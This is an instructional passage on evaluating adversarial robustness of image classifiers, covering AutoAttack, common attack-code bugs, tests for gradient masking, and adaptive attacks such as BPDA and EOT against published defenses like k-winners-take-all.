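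The DLR loss removes the attack's dependence on the scale of the logits. Its untargeted form divides the negative margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 if a defense multiplies every logit by 1,000. On one CIFAR-10 model with very large logits, APGD left 79.7% accuracy with cross-entropy, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.3%, and 41.2% with the targeted DLR loss.

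Using the same settings throughout, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 non-random models that Croce and Hein tested. For 13 of them, the difference was more than ten percentage points. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the original evaluation had used 180 restarts. Combining four attacks matters because three of them sometimes fail badly. APGD with cross-entropy left one model at 89.5% accuracy, while the targeted DLR version reduced it to zero. On all nine MNIST models, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did at least as well as any of the attacks that do.

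AutoAttack is only a baseline, and Croce and Hein call it a minimal test. For example, Croce and colleagues exposed its overestimate of k-winners-take-all's robustness by running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one. Pintor and colleagues ran AutoAttack's two APGD attacks, without the rest of the suite, on 100 images for each of several defenses. One defense combined JPEG compression with a layer that produces misleading gradients. Because APGD couldn't compute gradients through this defense, Pintor and colleagues attacked the undefended network and tested the resulting images on the defended one. The defense kept 51% accuracy against one version of APGD and 70% against the other. An attack that accounted for both components reduced accuracy to 1%.

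A student also has to choose the right mode of AutoAttack, because the standard version can make a randomized defense look more robust than it is. For these defenses, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step (a form of EOT), left out FAB and modified Square Attack.

### Common implementation errors

Most bugs in attack code don't produce an error message. They produce a believable number that is too high or too low.

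| Error | Typical symptom | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input scale | Clean accuracy near chance, or an attack that is far too weak or too strong | Print the smallest and largest pixel values that enter the model |
| Training mode left on | The same image gets different scores on different runs or in different batches | Classify one image twice, alone and in a batch |
| No projection | Robust accuracy is implausibly low | Measure the largest change to any pixel value |
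| No clipping to valid pixel values | The attack stops working once the images are saved as ordinary files | Look for values below 0 or above 1 |
| Sign left out of the PGD step | The image barely changes and the loss stays flat | Compare the average change with ε |
| Loss moves the wrong way | Accuracy under attack is higher than clean accuracy | Plot the loss at each step |
| Last image returned instead of the best | Accuracy sometimes rises with more steps | Count the images that fooled the model at any step |

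Scaling mistakes are easy to miss when the program normalizes each image by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. If the attack runs on the normalized image, a change of 8/255 corresponds to only about 2/255 in the original. Clipping to the range 0 to 1 then also distorts the image, because every pixel darker than average has a negative value and becomes zero. It is safest to make normalization the first step inside the model, so that the attack only handles unnormalized pixel values. Papers also use different scales. Mądry and colleagues write the CIFAR-10 budget as 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, and a student who enters that number in a program that uses the 0–1 scale removes the limit altogether.

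In training mode, a network may switch off random units or use averages from the current batch of images. This makes an ordinary model look like a randomized defense, and a student could lose days to it. Some defenses use randomness on purpose, so the student should check which mode the original evaluation script sets.

Some published evaluations have overstated robustness because they left out the sign of the gradient. Gradients are often tiny, and multiplying a gradient of 0.0001 by a step size of 0.01 changes a pixel value by only one millionth. Pintor and colleagues repeated an evaluation that had made this mistake on an adversarial example detector, and they measured 77% robust accuracy. When they restored the sign and doubled the number of steps to 100, robust accuracy fell to 1%.

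Pintor and colleagues were the first to describe the last error in the table. They found it in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. These versions returned only the image from the last step, even if the model classified it correctly and an image from an earlier step had fooled the model. This happened to 23% of the images when Pintor and colleagues reran the original evaluation of k-winners-take-all. The University of Idaho assignment recommends ART, so the error could easily have affected coursework. Students should check which version they have installed or add a few lines that save the best image. If the defense is randomized, they should also classify the saved image several more times, because it may have fooled the model by chance.

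### Matching the paper's own attack

Before trying a stronger attack, the student should reproduce the attack result in the defense's own paper. This means copying the loss, budget, step size, number of steps and restarts, and using the same test images if the paper identifies them. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, the student should get 45.8% accuracy under an attack with 20 steps of size 2/255. On a random sample of 1,000 images, a result from about 43% to 49% is consistent with that.

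If the student gets 55% accuracy, the new attack is weaker than the original, and the student can start looking for the cause in the table of errors. A result of 35% doesn't yet show that the new attack is stronger, because the images may exceed the budget. A smaller drop can have a harmless cause, such as saving the best image when the original code returned the last one. The student can confirm this by temporarily returning the last image as well.

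Sometimes a correct attack with the published settings doesn't match the paper's results because the paper's own attack has a bug. The student should then run the original script beside the new code and compare the images after each step to find where they first differ. That difference may explain why the defense looked robust. Once the results agree, or the student can explain why they don't, the student can change one setting at a time and know what caused each further drop in accuracy.

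## Finding out whether gradients are masked

A student's attack may match the paper's own result and still leave most images correctly classified. The model may be robust, so that few images have adversarial examples within the budget, or the attack may be missing adversarial examples that exist. The measured robust accuracy is the same either way, so the student needs other evidence.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a defense's evaluation to a mathematical proof. An error in a proof doesn't show that the theorem is false, but it removes the reason to believe it. Similarly, a student can show that an evaluation is unreliable before knowing how to break the defense. The gradients are the first thing to check because most standard attacks depend on them.

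### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking hides adversarial examples from an attack without removing them, and networks can learn it during training. For example, adversarial training against FGSM can produce a network whose gradient near each image points in a useless direction. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues described three kinds of "obfuscated gradients", their term for masking that the design of a defense makes unavoidable.

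Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defense includes a step with no useful derivative. In ten-level thermometer encoding, brightness values of 0.66 and 0.69 have the same code, so a small change to the pixel has no effect on the network and the gradient is zero. Just above 0.70, a seventh digit jumps from 0 to 1, and the gradient doesn't exist at the jump. The defense's designers built a substitute attack for these codes, but an encoded CIFAR-10 network still had 50% accuracy against it at a perturbation budget of 0.031, even without adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0% with BPDA, which uses a smooth stand-in for the encoding.

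Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defense. Stochastic activation pruning sets a random selection of each layer's outputs to zero and scales up the rest, so each gradient is computed on a network that the defense will probably never use again. Its designers tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation size of 0.031.

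Vanishing or exploding gradients occur in long chains of computation. PixelDefend runs a neural network repeatedly to rebuild an image, and the gradient has to pass back through every run. If each of 100 stages shrinks the gradient by 10%, about 0.003% of it remains. If each stage enlarges it by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold. The PixelDefend paper cites vanishing gradients and the amount of computation needed as reasons for not attacking the whole system.

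A defense can have more than one of these problems. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, also divided by numbers very close to zero, which made its gradients explode. Other kinds of masking don't fit the 2018 list. *Auto-ART* describes imbalanced gradients, where one term of the attack's loss dominates the others and points the search in a poor direction. An attack designed for this problem did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

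### A saturated loss, worked by hand

Suppose a two-class network gives an image a logit of 2 for the correct label and 0 for the wrong one. A "defense" then multiplies all logits by 100. The larger logit stays larger, so the predicted labels and the model's true robustness don't change.

If the correct logit exceeds the wrong one by a margin m, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^−m), which is almost exactly e^−m when m is large.

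| | Original logits | Logits multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 200 |
| Probability of the wrong class | 0.12 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷, stored as 0 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.13 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷, stored as 0 |
| Gradient of the loss | Nonzero | Exactly 0 |
| Change that FGSM makes | ε at each pixel value | None |

The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the loss and its gradient to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original picture. PGD changes the picture only through its random start. If the network gives every test image a margin this large, accuracy under FGSM equals clean accuracy at any budget, and the defense appears to stop the attack completely.

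The attacker can avoid the problem by applying the margin loss to the original logits. This loss starts at −2 and involves no exponentials. Suppose the picture has 3,072 pixel values and the margin's slope has an average absolute value of 0.03 across them. If the margin changes roughly linearly, an FGSM step of 8/255 lowers it by 3,072 × 8/255 × 0.03, or about 2.9. The margin falls from 2 to −0.9, so the network misclassifies the picture. The multiplied margin would work too, because multiplying a gradient by 100 doesn't change its signs.

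Saturation also occurs in undefended networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examines classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble. For one mark, a ResNet-20 network produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong class was about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the software rounded to zero, so the gradient was also zero. For a similar-looking mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, the gradient was nonzero.

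When the researchers let the attack change every pixel by the full brightness range, a ResNet-20 trained on simple marks kept 100% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack, but an attack on the difference between the logits reduced it to 0%. At 8/255, both attacks left accuracy at 100%. Finding masked gradients therefore doesn't show that a model is weak at the budget in its threat model, and the student still has to repair the attack and run it again.

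Dividing the logits by a constant is a quick test for saturation, since it doesn't change the predicted labels. Tramèr and colleagues tried this in 2020 on a defense whose largest logit was usually near 0 and the rest near −200. Accuracy under attack fell from 24% to 18%, which confirmed that the loss was part of the problem. They reduced accuracy to below 0.5% only after designing a loss around the way the defense chooses its labels.

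### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that shouldn't occur if a gradient attack is working properly. A student can check for all of them without first understanding the defense.

The first sign of masking is that a one-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than an iterative attack such as PGD. PGD has more chances to improve an image, so if it does worse, it has probably gotten stuck. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step for a single image and trying smaller steps if the loss doesn't mostly move in the right direction. Comparing the two attacks can't detect a gradient of exactly zero, as in the saturated example, because both then fail equally.

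A black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is another sign of masked gradients, since a white-box attacker can use any black-box method. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found this in a popular form of adversarial training. They trained CIFAR-100 networks with identical settings and different random seeds. Two of the networks compare as follows.

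| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, masked network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

If PGD were the only attack used, the masked network would seem more robust than the other, although it is only about half as robust. With these settings, Square Attack beat PGD by at least eight percentage points on seven of ten networks. When the researchers doubled the batch size to 512, this happened on none of ten. A model that a student adversarially trains as a control therefore needs the same checks as the defense.

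A weak black-box attack makes this comparison unreliable. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks, which use images made on a substitute model, typically succeed less than half the time. Attacks that query the model may need more than 100,000 queries per image, and Carlini and colleagues found in 2019 that these attacks did poorly against randomized models. *Fluently Lying* (2026), which examines attacks on an object detector, argues that the detector's gradients are not obfuscated, partly on the grounds that transfer attacks had almost no effect while white-box attacks had a large one. That is weak evidence because the transfer attacks may have been poor, and the researchers left query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack suite for later. Students should also compare attacks image by image, because a white-box attack can do better on average and still fail on images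 where a black-box attack succeeds.

An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, because it can replace the picture with one from another class. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defense that classifies images with a generative model, a network that also learns to reconstruct its inputs. In the original evaluation, attacks with a budget of 0.5 on MNIST failed to reduce accuracy to zero, although that budget is enough to turn any digit into a gray square. Such a failure is strong evidence that the search is broken. Success is much weaker evidence that the search works, because a poor search may find an adversarial example in a huge region but miss those within 8/255.

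Random search shouldn't find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a few hundred thousand random samples on each of about a hundred images. At 200,000 samples per image, that takes 20 million classifications but no gradient computations. Random search is so inefficient on images with thousands of pixel values that finding nothing is only weak evidence against masking. A positive result can also mislead. On the generative classifier, a few thousand random tries per image cut MNIST accuracy below 50%, but the model also mislabeled unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time because of its randomness. Many of the apparent successes came from this randomness, so the student should classify each successful image again several times.

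The last sign is an attack that doesn't improve as the budget grows. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so accuracy under attack should never rise with the budget. For a ResNet-20 trained on harder ballot marks, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose from 16.8% at 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255. The attack on the logits reduced accuracy to 0% at both budgets. But accuracy that falls smoothly doesn't rule out masked gradients, since an attack can improve with the budget and still miss many adversarial examples at every budget.

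### Measuring the gradient directly

More direct tests examine the gradient itself. One compares the slope that the software computes with a slope measured by moving the image slightly. For a direction v and a small distance η, the measured slope is:

(L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)) / 2η

*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defense that filters images, used this test on ImageNet with ten random directions per image and three values of η. The researchers kept the defense's random draws the same for both measurements, because otherwise the randomness could cause a difference between them. The gradients had a median length of 1.67, and the computed and measured slopes generally differed by 0.001 to 0.01. The researchers concluded that the defense did not mask its gradients.

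A student who repeats this test should compare the error with the size of the slope. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so a gradient of length 1.67 has a typical slope of only about 0.004 in a random direction. An absolute error of 0.01 would be larger than the slope. Testing along the gradient's direction, where the slope should be 1.67, avoids this problem.

Even a correct gradient may be useless. In k-winners-take-all, the loss is roughly flat over a tiny region and then jumps, and Tramèr and colleagues saw many jumps when they changed an image by no more than 0.1%. A measurement with a very small η could match the computed slope perfectly and still miss the jumps, which larger values of η would reveal.

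Li and colleagues check whether an attack has converged using the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), a score that estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if the gradient at the attack's final image held everywhere. For example, if a pixel value has moved up by 3 on the 0–255 scale, the budget allows 8, and the loss rises by 0.02 for each further step, the 5 remaining steps add 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 to the score. A score near zero should mean the attack has little room to improve, and a high score may indicate masking. However, a gradient of exactly zero also produces a score of zero, so the saturated example would pass this check.

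Their second measure compares the signs of the gradient at different steps of the attack. If the signs keep changing, the steps probably undo one another. In the training run that Li and colleagues followed closely, both measures changed sharply when masking appeared, while accuracy under PGD changed only slightly.

*Auto-ART* combines FOSC with a fast index of how well a network separates the classes internally. In tests on CIFAR-10 models, 92% of the configurations it flagged had masked gradients. A flag is therefore worth investigating, but the 92% doesn't measure how many masked models went unflagged.

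*Keep It Real* uses an even simpler test that replaces the defense's gradient with random noise. If the attack does about as well as before, the real gradient was contributing almost nothing. The noise attack matched the original one on an image compressor called Hyperprior, so the researchers attributed the compressor's apparent robustness to masking.

### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned the most common problems into six automatic indicators, each with a suggested repair.

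| Indicator | What triggers it | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or the program can't compute it | Attack the logits or use a smooth stand-in |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by an average of 10% or more at 100 random points very close to the image | Average many gradients |
| Silent success | The last image fails, but an earlier one fooled the model | Return the best image |
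| Incomplete optimization | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute model but not the defense | Attack the whole defense |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no budget limit | Change the loss |

The order of the tests saves time. The student checks the first two indicators on about ten images and makes any repairs before running the full attack. The next three indicators use the results of that attack. If none of them explains a failure, the student tries an unconstrained attack on another small sample.

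Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defenses, and each original evaluation triggered at least one. Repairing the evaluations reduced robust accuracy from 32–95% to 0–9%. The 9% was for k-winners-take-all, where two indicators were still triggered on some images, which suggests that a better attack could reduce accuracy further. An undefended network and an adversarially trained one triggered no indicators. The researchers mostly chose defenses whose evaluations they already knew to be wrong, so the test shows that the indicators detect known failures but is weaker evidence that they would detect new ones.

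Pintor and colleagues also ran two of AutoAttack's attacks on six well-regarded robust models. The unconstrained indicator fired on all six, for between two and ten of the ten images tested. They call these evaluations unreliable, but the warning doesn't show that the models' robust accuracy is wrong. Five of the six came from RobustBench, where other attacks have rarely lowered a model's accuracy more than a point below its AutoAttack figure. An attack can fail with a large perturbation budget and still be close to the best possible at 8/255.

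### Planting adversarial examples

The indicators watch an attack run. Zimmermann and colleagues instead plant adversarial examples in a copy of the defense and see whether the attack can find them. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Sample many altered versions of the image well inside the budget and one or more at its edge.
2. Run them all through the defended network, up to but not including its last layer.
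3. Train a new last layer to put the inner versions in one class and those at the edge in another, and skip the image if it can't separate them perfectly.
4. Attack the modified network with the same method and settings as in the original evaluation.

The original image belongs to the inner class, so every version at the edge is now an adversarial example. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds such an example, and an attack passes if it scores at least 0.95. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the new layer's logits to match the original range, so that a saturated loss stays saturated.

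The student should also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack has steps. If the random search does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative. More inner samples make the test harder, and more samples at the edge make it easier. For a defense with a detector, the attack has to pass two versions of the test, looking for planted examples that the detector accepts in one and planted examples that the detector rejects in the other. Without the second version, an attack that ignores the detector could pass.

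The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defenses failed the test. One of these defenses, which trains a network with guidance from a teacher model, had never been broken and had a claimed robust accuracy of 60.15%. The attack in its original evaluation scored 0.04 on the test. Zimmermann and colleagues found that some layers were still in training mode during the attack. They fixed this and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, which raised the test score to 1.0. The improved attack cut the defense's robust accuracy to 1% or less.

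The two flawed evaluations that passed show what the test can miss. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the model's predicted label instead of its true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The modified network classifies every original image correctly, so this error had no effect in the test. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test any harder.

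An attack can fail the test and still break a defense. Four of the improved attacks that had broken these defenses also scored below 0.95, so even stronger attacks may exist. The test is easiest to apply when the last layer is linear, as in most classifiers. Defenses that choose labels in other ways need a modified version.

### Locating the cause

Once a check fails, the student can switch off parts of the defense to look for the component responsible. Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing a randomized defense to a single random draw. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't the only problem. If it succeeds, the student can restore the randomness gradually and see whether the attack's success rate falls.

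The same approach works for other components, including ones that nobody added for security. In the defense with error-correcting codes, the unstable arithmetic came from exponentials and logarithms that combined the outputs of several networks. When Tramèr and colleagues removed some of these operations and attacked the margin, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from the claimed 57% to below 20%. Repeating the attack with different targets and starting points brought accuracy below 5%.

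### When a defense seems to pass

The paper on error-correcting codes argued that its defense did not rely on gradient masking. It cited the rapid fall in its graph of accuracy against budget as "crucial evidence" of real robustness. But accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, far above random guessing, and Tramèr and colleagues read the same graph as a clear sign of masking. Other defenses they broke in 2020 had also come with arguments that their gradients were sound.

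Passing every check wouldn't settle the question either, even if the checks were run correctly. Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn that a completely ineffective defense could pass every check. The checks can also pass when the gradients are fine but the attack has the wrong goal.

"The Odds are Odd" shows how this happens. It proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits shift in a suspicious way, and it claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear signs of a problem in the evaluation. PGD fooled the classifier but also made it far more confident than it is on ordinary images, which helped the detector catch the attack. Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's goal to matching the logits of an unaltered image from another class. Once they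 also averaged over the noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the images.

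## Building the adaptive attack, with two worked breaks

Once a student knows why the standard attack fails, they should make the smallest change that lets it succeed. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) kept every attack close to ordinary gradient descent and added complexity only when a simpler version failed. A simple attack is easier to repair because its failure has few possible causes.

The work has five steps:

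1. Read the code along with the paper, and write down what the defense does to an image at test time. The theory behind a defense often matters less. One of the thirteen papers in the 2020 study contained a great deal of theory, but its classifier simply chose the nearest of several fixed points.
2. State in one sentence why the defense should stop an attack.
3. Find the part that stops the standard attack.
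4. Choose the simplest change that removes this obstacle.
5. Test one change at a time. Keep it if accuracy falls and drop it if not. If no change works, go back to step 2.

For ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture, the sentence for step 2 might be "Deleting and rebuilding pixels destroys the attacker's small changes." This hinders PGD because the reconstruction has no usable gradient and the deleted pixels differ every time. The attack in the ME-Net paper dealt with the reconstruction but not the randomness. Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced that attack on the version of ME-Net without adversarial training, which kept 35% accuracy. Averaging 40 gradients at each step lowered this to 15%. They then tried a more exact gradient for the pixel deletion, but abandoned it because the attack did slightly worse. Because they tested the changes separately, they knew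 that the averaging had lowered the accuracy.

Six themes recur in the thirteen attacks. Most of the defenses illustrate more than one.

| Theme | Defenses it applies to, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defense, including any filter in front of the classifier | 7 |
| Find the parts that matter and aim at those | 6 |
| Change the attack's goal if another goal is easier to pursue | 6 |
| Use a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success | 5 |
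| Try other ways of optimizing the same loss | 5 |
| If the defense includes adversarial training, train against a strong adaptive attack | 3 |

An attack can succeed without following these guidelines. The EMPIR defense labels an input by majority vote among three networks of different numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, although they knew that a high average doesn't guarantee a majority. They planned to design a better loss if this attack failed, but it cut EMPIR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5%.

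### Replacing a step that has no useful gradient

BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) gets an attack past a step such as rounding or JPEG compression. The attack runs the real defense to compute the loss, then uses a smooth stand-in for the troublesome step when it computes the gradient. For a model f(g(x)) with a filter g that barely changes the picture, the simplest stand-in returns its input unchanged. Its derivative is 1, which gives

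∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the filtered image g(x).

Suppose g rounds a single pixel's value to the nearest tenth, and the loss is u² for a rounded value u. A pixel value of 0.34 rounds to 0.3. The true gradient is zero because a tiny change doesn't change the rounded value. BPDA instead uses the slope of u² at 0.3, which is 0.6, so the attack raises the pixel value. A step of 0.02 takes it to 0.36, which rounds to 0.4, and the loss rises from 0.09 to 0.16. With steps of 0.005, the attack would need several steps to change the loss.

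In PyTorch, the expression `x + (g(x) - x).detach()` has the value of g(x) but the gradient of x, so a student can implement BPDA in one line of code. If g lies deeper in the network or its output doesn't resemble its input, the student has to find a smooth function that approximates g.

The stand-in belongs only in the backward pass, where the attack computes gradients. Athalye and colleagues found that using it in the forward pass as well failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding. They also found that BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack, because each gradient is slightly wrong.

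BPDA works only if the stand-in is close to the real function, so the student should measure how far g(x) is from x. Tramèr and colleagues found that the output of ME-Net's reconstruction step looked roughly like the picture with pixels missing, not like the original. They also examined a detector that counts the attack steps needed to change an image's label. Its designers had used BPDA to attack it, but a step count has no obvious smooth stand-in. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that BPDA suits functions that are already almost differentiable.

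Some filters run a long optimization whose gradients vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues avoid differentiating through it by writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the filter g leaves unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z). If the filter replaces each image with the closest one an image generator can make, h can be the generator itself. The attack then searches over z and skips the filter.

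### Averaging over randomness

EOT (expectation over transformation) is the usual method for defenses that make random choices. Let r stand for those choices and L for the loss. The attacker wants to raise the average loss over all values of r, and can estimate its gradient from n random draws:

∇ₓ E[L(fᵣ(x))] = E[∇ₓ L(fᵣ(x))] ≈ (1/n) × (sum of the n gradients).

Averaging n draws shrinks the noise in the estimate by a factor of √n, so 16 draws reduce it to a quarter and 100 draws to a tenth. The attack has to average at every step. Restarting it many times, as the ME-Net paper did, doesn't have the same effect, because every restart follows equally noisy gradients.

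Some defense designers now build adaptive attacks themselves. *ATAC* (2025) proposes a defense that corrects suspicious images before CLIP classifies them, and describes two attacks designed against it. One uses EOT over the whole pipeline and also steers images to trigger the correction. This is the right kind of test, although an outsider may still find a stronger attack.

### Redesigning the loss

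An attack can have perfect gradients and still fail because it optimizes the wrong loss. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. They found an inconsistent loss in the evaluation of the defense that trains a separate detector for each class. In one version of this defense, an ordinary classifier picks a label, and the system rejects the image if the detector for that label gives a low score.

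To get past this check, an attacker only has to raise the score of the detector for the wrong label that the classifier has chosen. Once the original attack had fooled the classifier, it raised the highest detector score among all the wrong classes, even if the classifier had chosen a different class. Suppose the classifier labels a cat as a dog, and the detectors for dog and truck score 1 and 2. Raising the truck score to 5 increases the loss but doesn't help get the image accepted as a dog.

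Tramèr and colleagues targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn. Their attack first made the classifier choose that label by a small margin, then raised the score of the matching detector. They kept the best result across the nine labels. With the system set to reject 5% of natural images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

The attack on the defense that chooses the nearest of several fixed points needed an even simpler change. The network turns an image x into a list of features h(x), and the attack minimizes ‖h(x) − μₜ‖², where μₜ is the fixed point for a wrong class t. The defense uses the same distance to choose its label, so reducing the loss moves the image closer to being misclassified.

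### Fooling a classifier and a detector together

The traditional way to get past a detector as well as the classifier is to add the two goals together and minimize

L(x′) + λ × d(x′),

where L is low when the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wants, d is the detector's suspicion score, and λ sets their relative importance. If λ is too small, the attack fools the classifier but not the detector. If it is too large, the image looks innocent but keeps its correct label.

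*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) calls this "perturbation waste". The attack can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, and it may use most of that on a condition it has already met. The best λ can also change during the attack, so sometimes no fixed value works throughout. The paper's attack instead works on one condition at a time, a method that grew out of the honeypot break described below.

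### Matching internal features

Many detectors look for something odd in a network's internal signals. Instead of designing a loss for each test the detector performs, the attacker can copy the signals of an ordinary image. The student picks an unaltered image x* from another class and changes x until the two produce nearly the same values at some layer z:

minimize ‖z(x′) − z(x*)‖².

Any test computed from those values should then give nearly the same result for both images.

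Tramèr and colleagues used this approach against "The Odds are Odd", a noise-based detector that caught the overconfident images PGD produces. Attacks that look for the smallest change don't help, because their images lie so close to the boundary between two classes that noise easily changes the label. An ordinary image is neither overconfident nor that close to a boundary, so copying its logits avoids both problems. With logit matching alone, the detector still caught 17% of the attacked images, and adding EOT got those past it too. The detector's designers had also tried EOT, but with the usual PGD loss, which still produced overconfident images.

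Feature matching also simplified the attack on the generative classifier, a defense with several networks, four scoring terms and a detector. Tramèr and colleagues first tried to minimize the detector's score, which was slow and didn't work. But on CIFAR-10, the whole defense took its input from one ordinary network. Changing an image so that this network's output matched its output for an image of another class fooled the classifier and detector every time.

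This approach will probably work less well against an adversarially trained classifier, because small changes to an image affect its internal signals much less.

### Searching without gradients

When no gradient is useful, the attacker can query the model and observe its outputs. Score-based attacks use the output scores, while decision-based attacks use only the predicted label.

These attacks need adapting too. The AAA-sine defense changes a model's output scores to mislead attackers who are trying to lower a particular score. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes a simple adaptive attack that lowers the score as usual until it has made no progress for a set number of tries, then alternates between lowering and raising it. Accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

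For the detector that counts attack steps, Tramèr and colleagues combined an ordinary attack with a search along a line. The detector rejects images whose predictions change under noise, as well as images that take too many steps to change. The first test catches images too close to the boundary between classes, and the second catches images too far from it. PGD produced an image x′ that the network misclassified with high confidence, and the attack then looked for a suitable blend:

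αx′ + (1 − α)x, with α between 0 and 1.

Trying 1,000 values of α sometimes missed the narrow range that worked, because α had to be below 0.0001. A binary search found a working value much faster. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced accuracy to zero and evaded the detector every time, without needing to differentiate the step count.

### First case: k-winners-take-all

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) presents a network designed to have useless gradients. The network keeps only the k largest values in each layer, typically the top 10%, whereas an ordinary network usually sets negative values to zero.

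Suppose a layer produces the values 0.90, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.10, and k is 2. The network keeps 0.90 and 0.51 and sets the others to zero. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 0.52, the network keeps the third value instead of the second. If the next layer multiplies the second value by 3 and the third by −3, their combined contribution jumps from 1.53 to −1.56. Such changes in one layer cause more changes in the next.

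The sentence for step 2 could therefore be "The gradient at one point barely predicts the loss a short distance away." Xiao and colleagues knew of no smooth approximation that would make BPDA possible, and expected the errors of any approximation to build up from layer to layer. They tested black-box attacks only by transferring adversarial images from other networks.

Tramèr and colleagues began with ordinary PGD, using 400 steps where the original evaluation had used at most 40. The loss jumped around, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Flat stretches and sudden jumps in the loss explained this behavior and suggested smoothing the loss over a wider area, even though the defense isn't random.

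If δ is random noise with standard deviation σ, the smoothed loss is the average of L(x + δ). Its gradient can be estimated without differentiating the network:

∇ E[L(x + δ)] = E[δ × (L(x + δ) − L(x − δ))] / (2σ²).

The attacker picks a random direction, moves the image a little forward and backward along it, and measures the difference in loss, then averages the results over many such directions. This method can find which way the loss rises even when the loss is shaped like a staircase, with zero slope on every step.

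In their shorter conference paper, Tramèr and colleagues describe estimating the gradient from such differences, but the formula in the full version averages the network's own gradients at nearby points. The two methods agree for a smooth loss but not for one with jumps, because the average gradient includes only the slope between the jumps. A student should use the differences first and try averaging gradients as a separate experiment.

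With 20,000 nearby points at each of 100 steps, the attack broke both versions of the defense on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network with k-winners-take-all | Claimed accuracy | After the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

In the original evaluation, an adversarially trained network without the new component kept 43.6%. So the component removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides. As with thermometer encoding, this is probably because the attack used in training was too weak.

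SecML-Torch turns this case into a short exercise on five CIFAR-10 images and an adversarially trained network.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Images still correct |
|---|---|---|
| PGD from the Foolbox library | 100% | 5 |
| SecML-Torch's own PGD, which keeps the best image found | 60% | 3 |
| The same PGD with the gradient estimated from nearby points | 20% | 1 |

Keeping the best image lowers accuracy from 100% to 60%, and the adaptive change lowers it from 60% to 20%. The exercise is useful because it separates these two effects, but with only five images, each one accounts for 20 percentage points, so the results are a poor estimate of the model's accuracy on the full test set.

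The notebook's text describes 50 steps and a budget of 0.03, but its code runs 100 steps at 8/255, or about 0.031. A student should report the settings in the code. The lines that run the final attack are also commented out because they take a long time, and the page displays a saved result, so a student who runs the notebook unchanged will see the 20% without having carried out the attack.

The exercise uses 300 nearby points per step, or at least 30,000 model evaluations per image, while the attack by Tramèr and colleagues uses 2 million. Those 2 million evaluations would take about 74 minutes per image at the earlier estimate of 450 gradients per second. Estimating gradients from differences should be quicker because it needs no backward passes, but a student will still want to start with few points and a handful of images.

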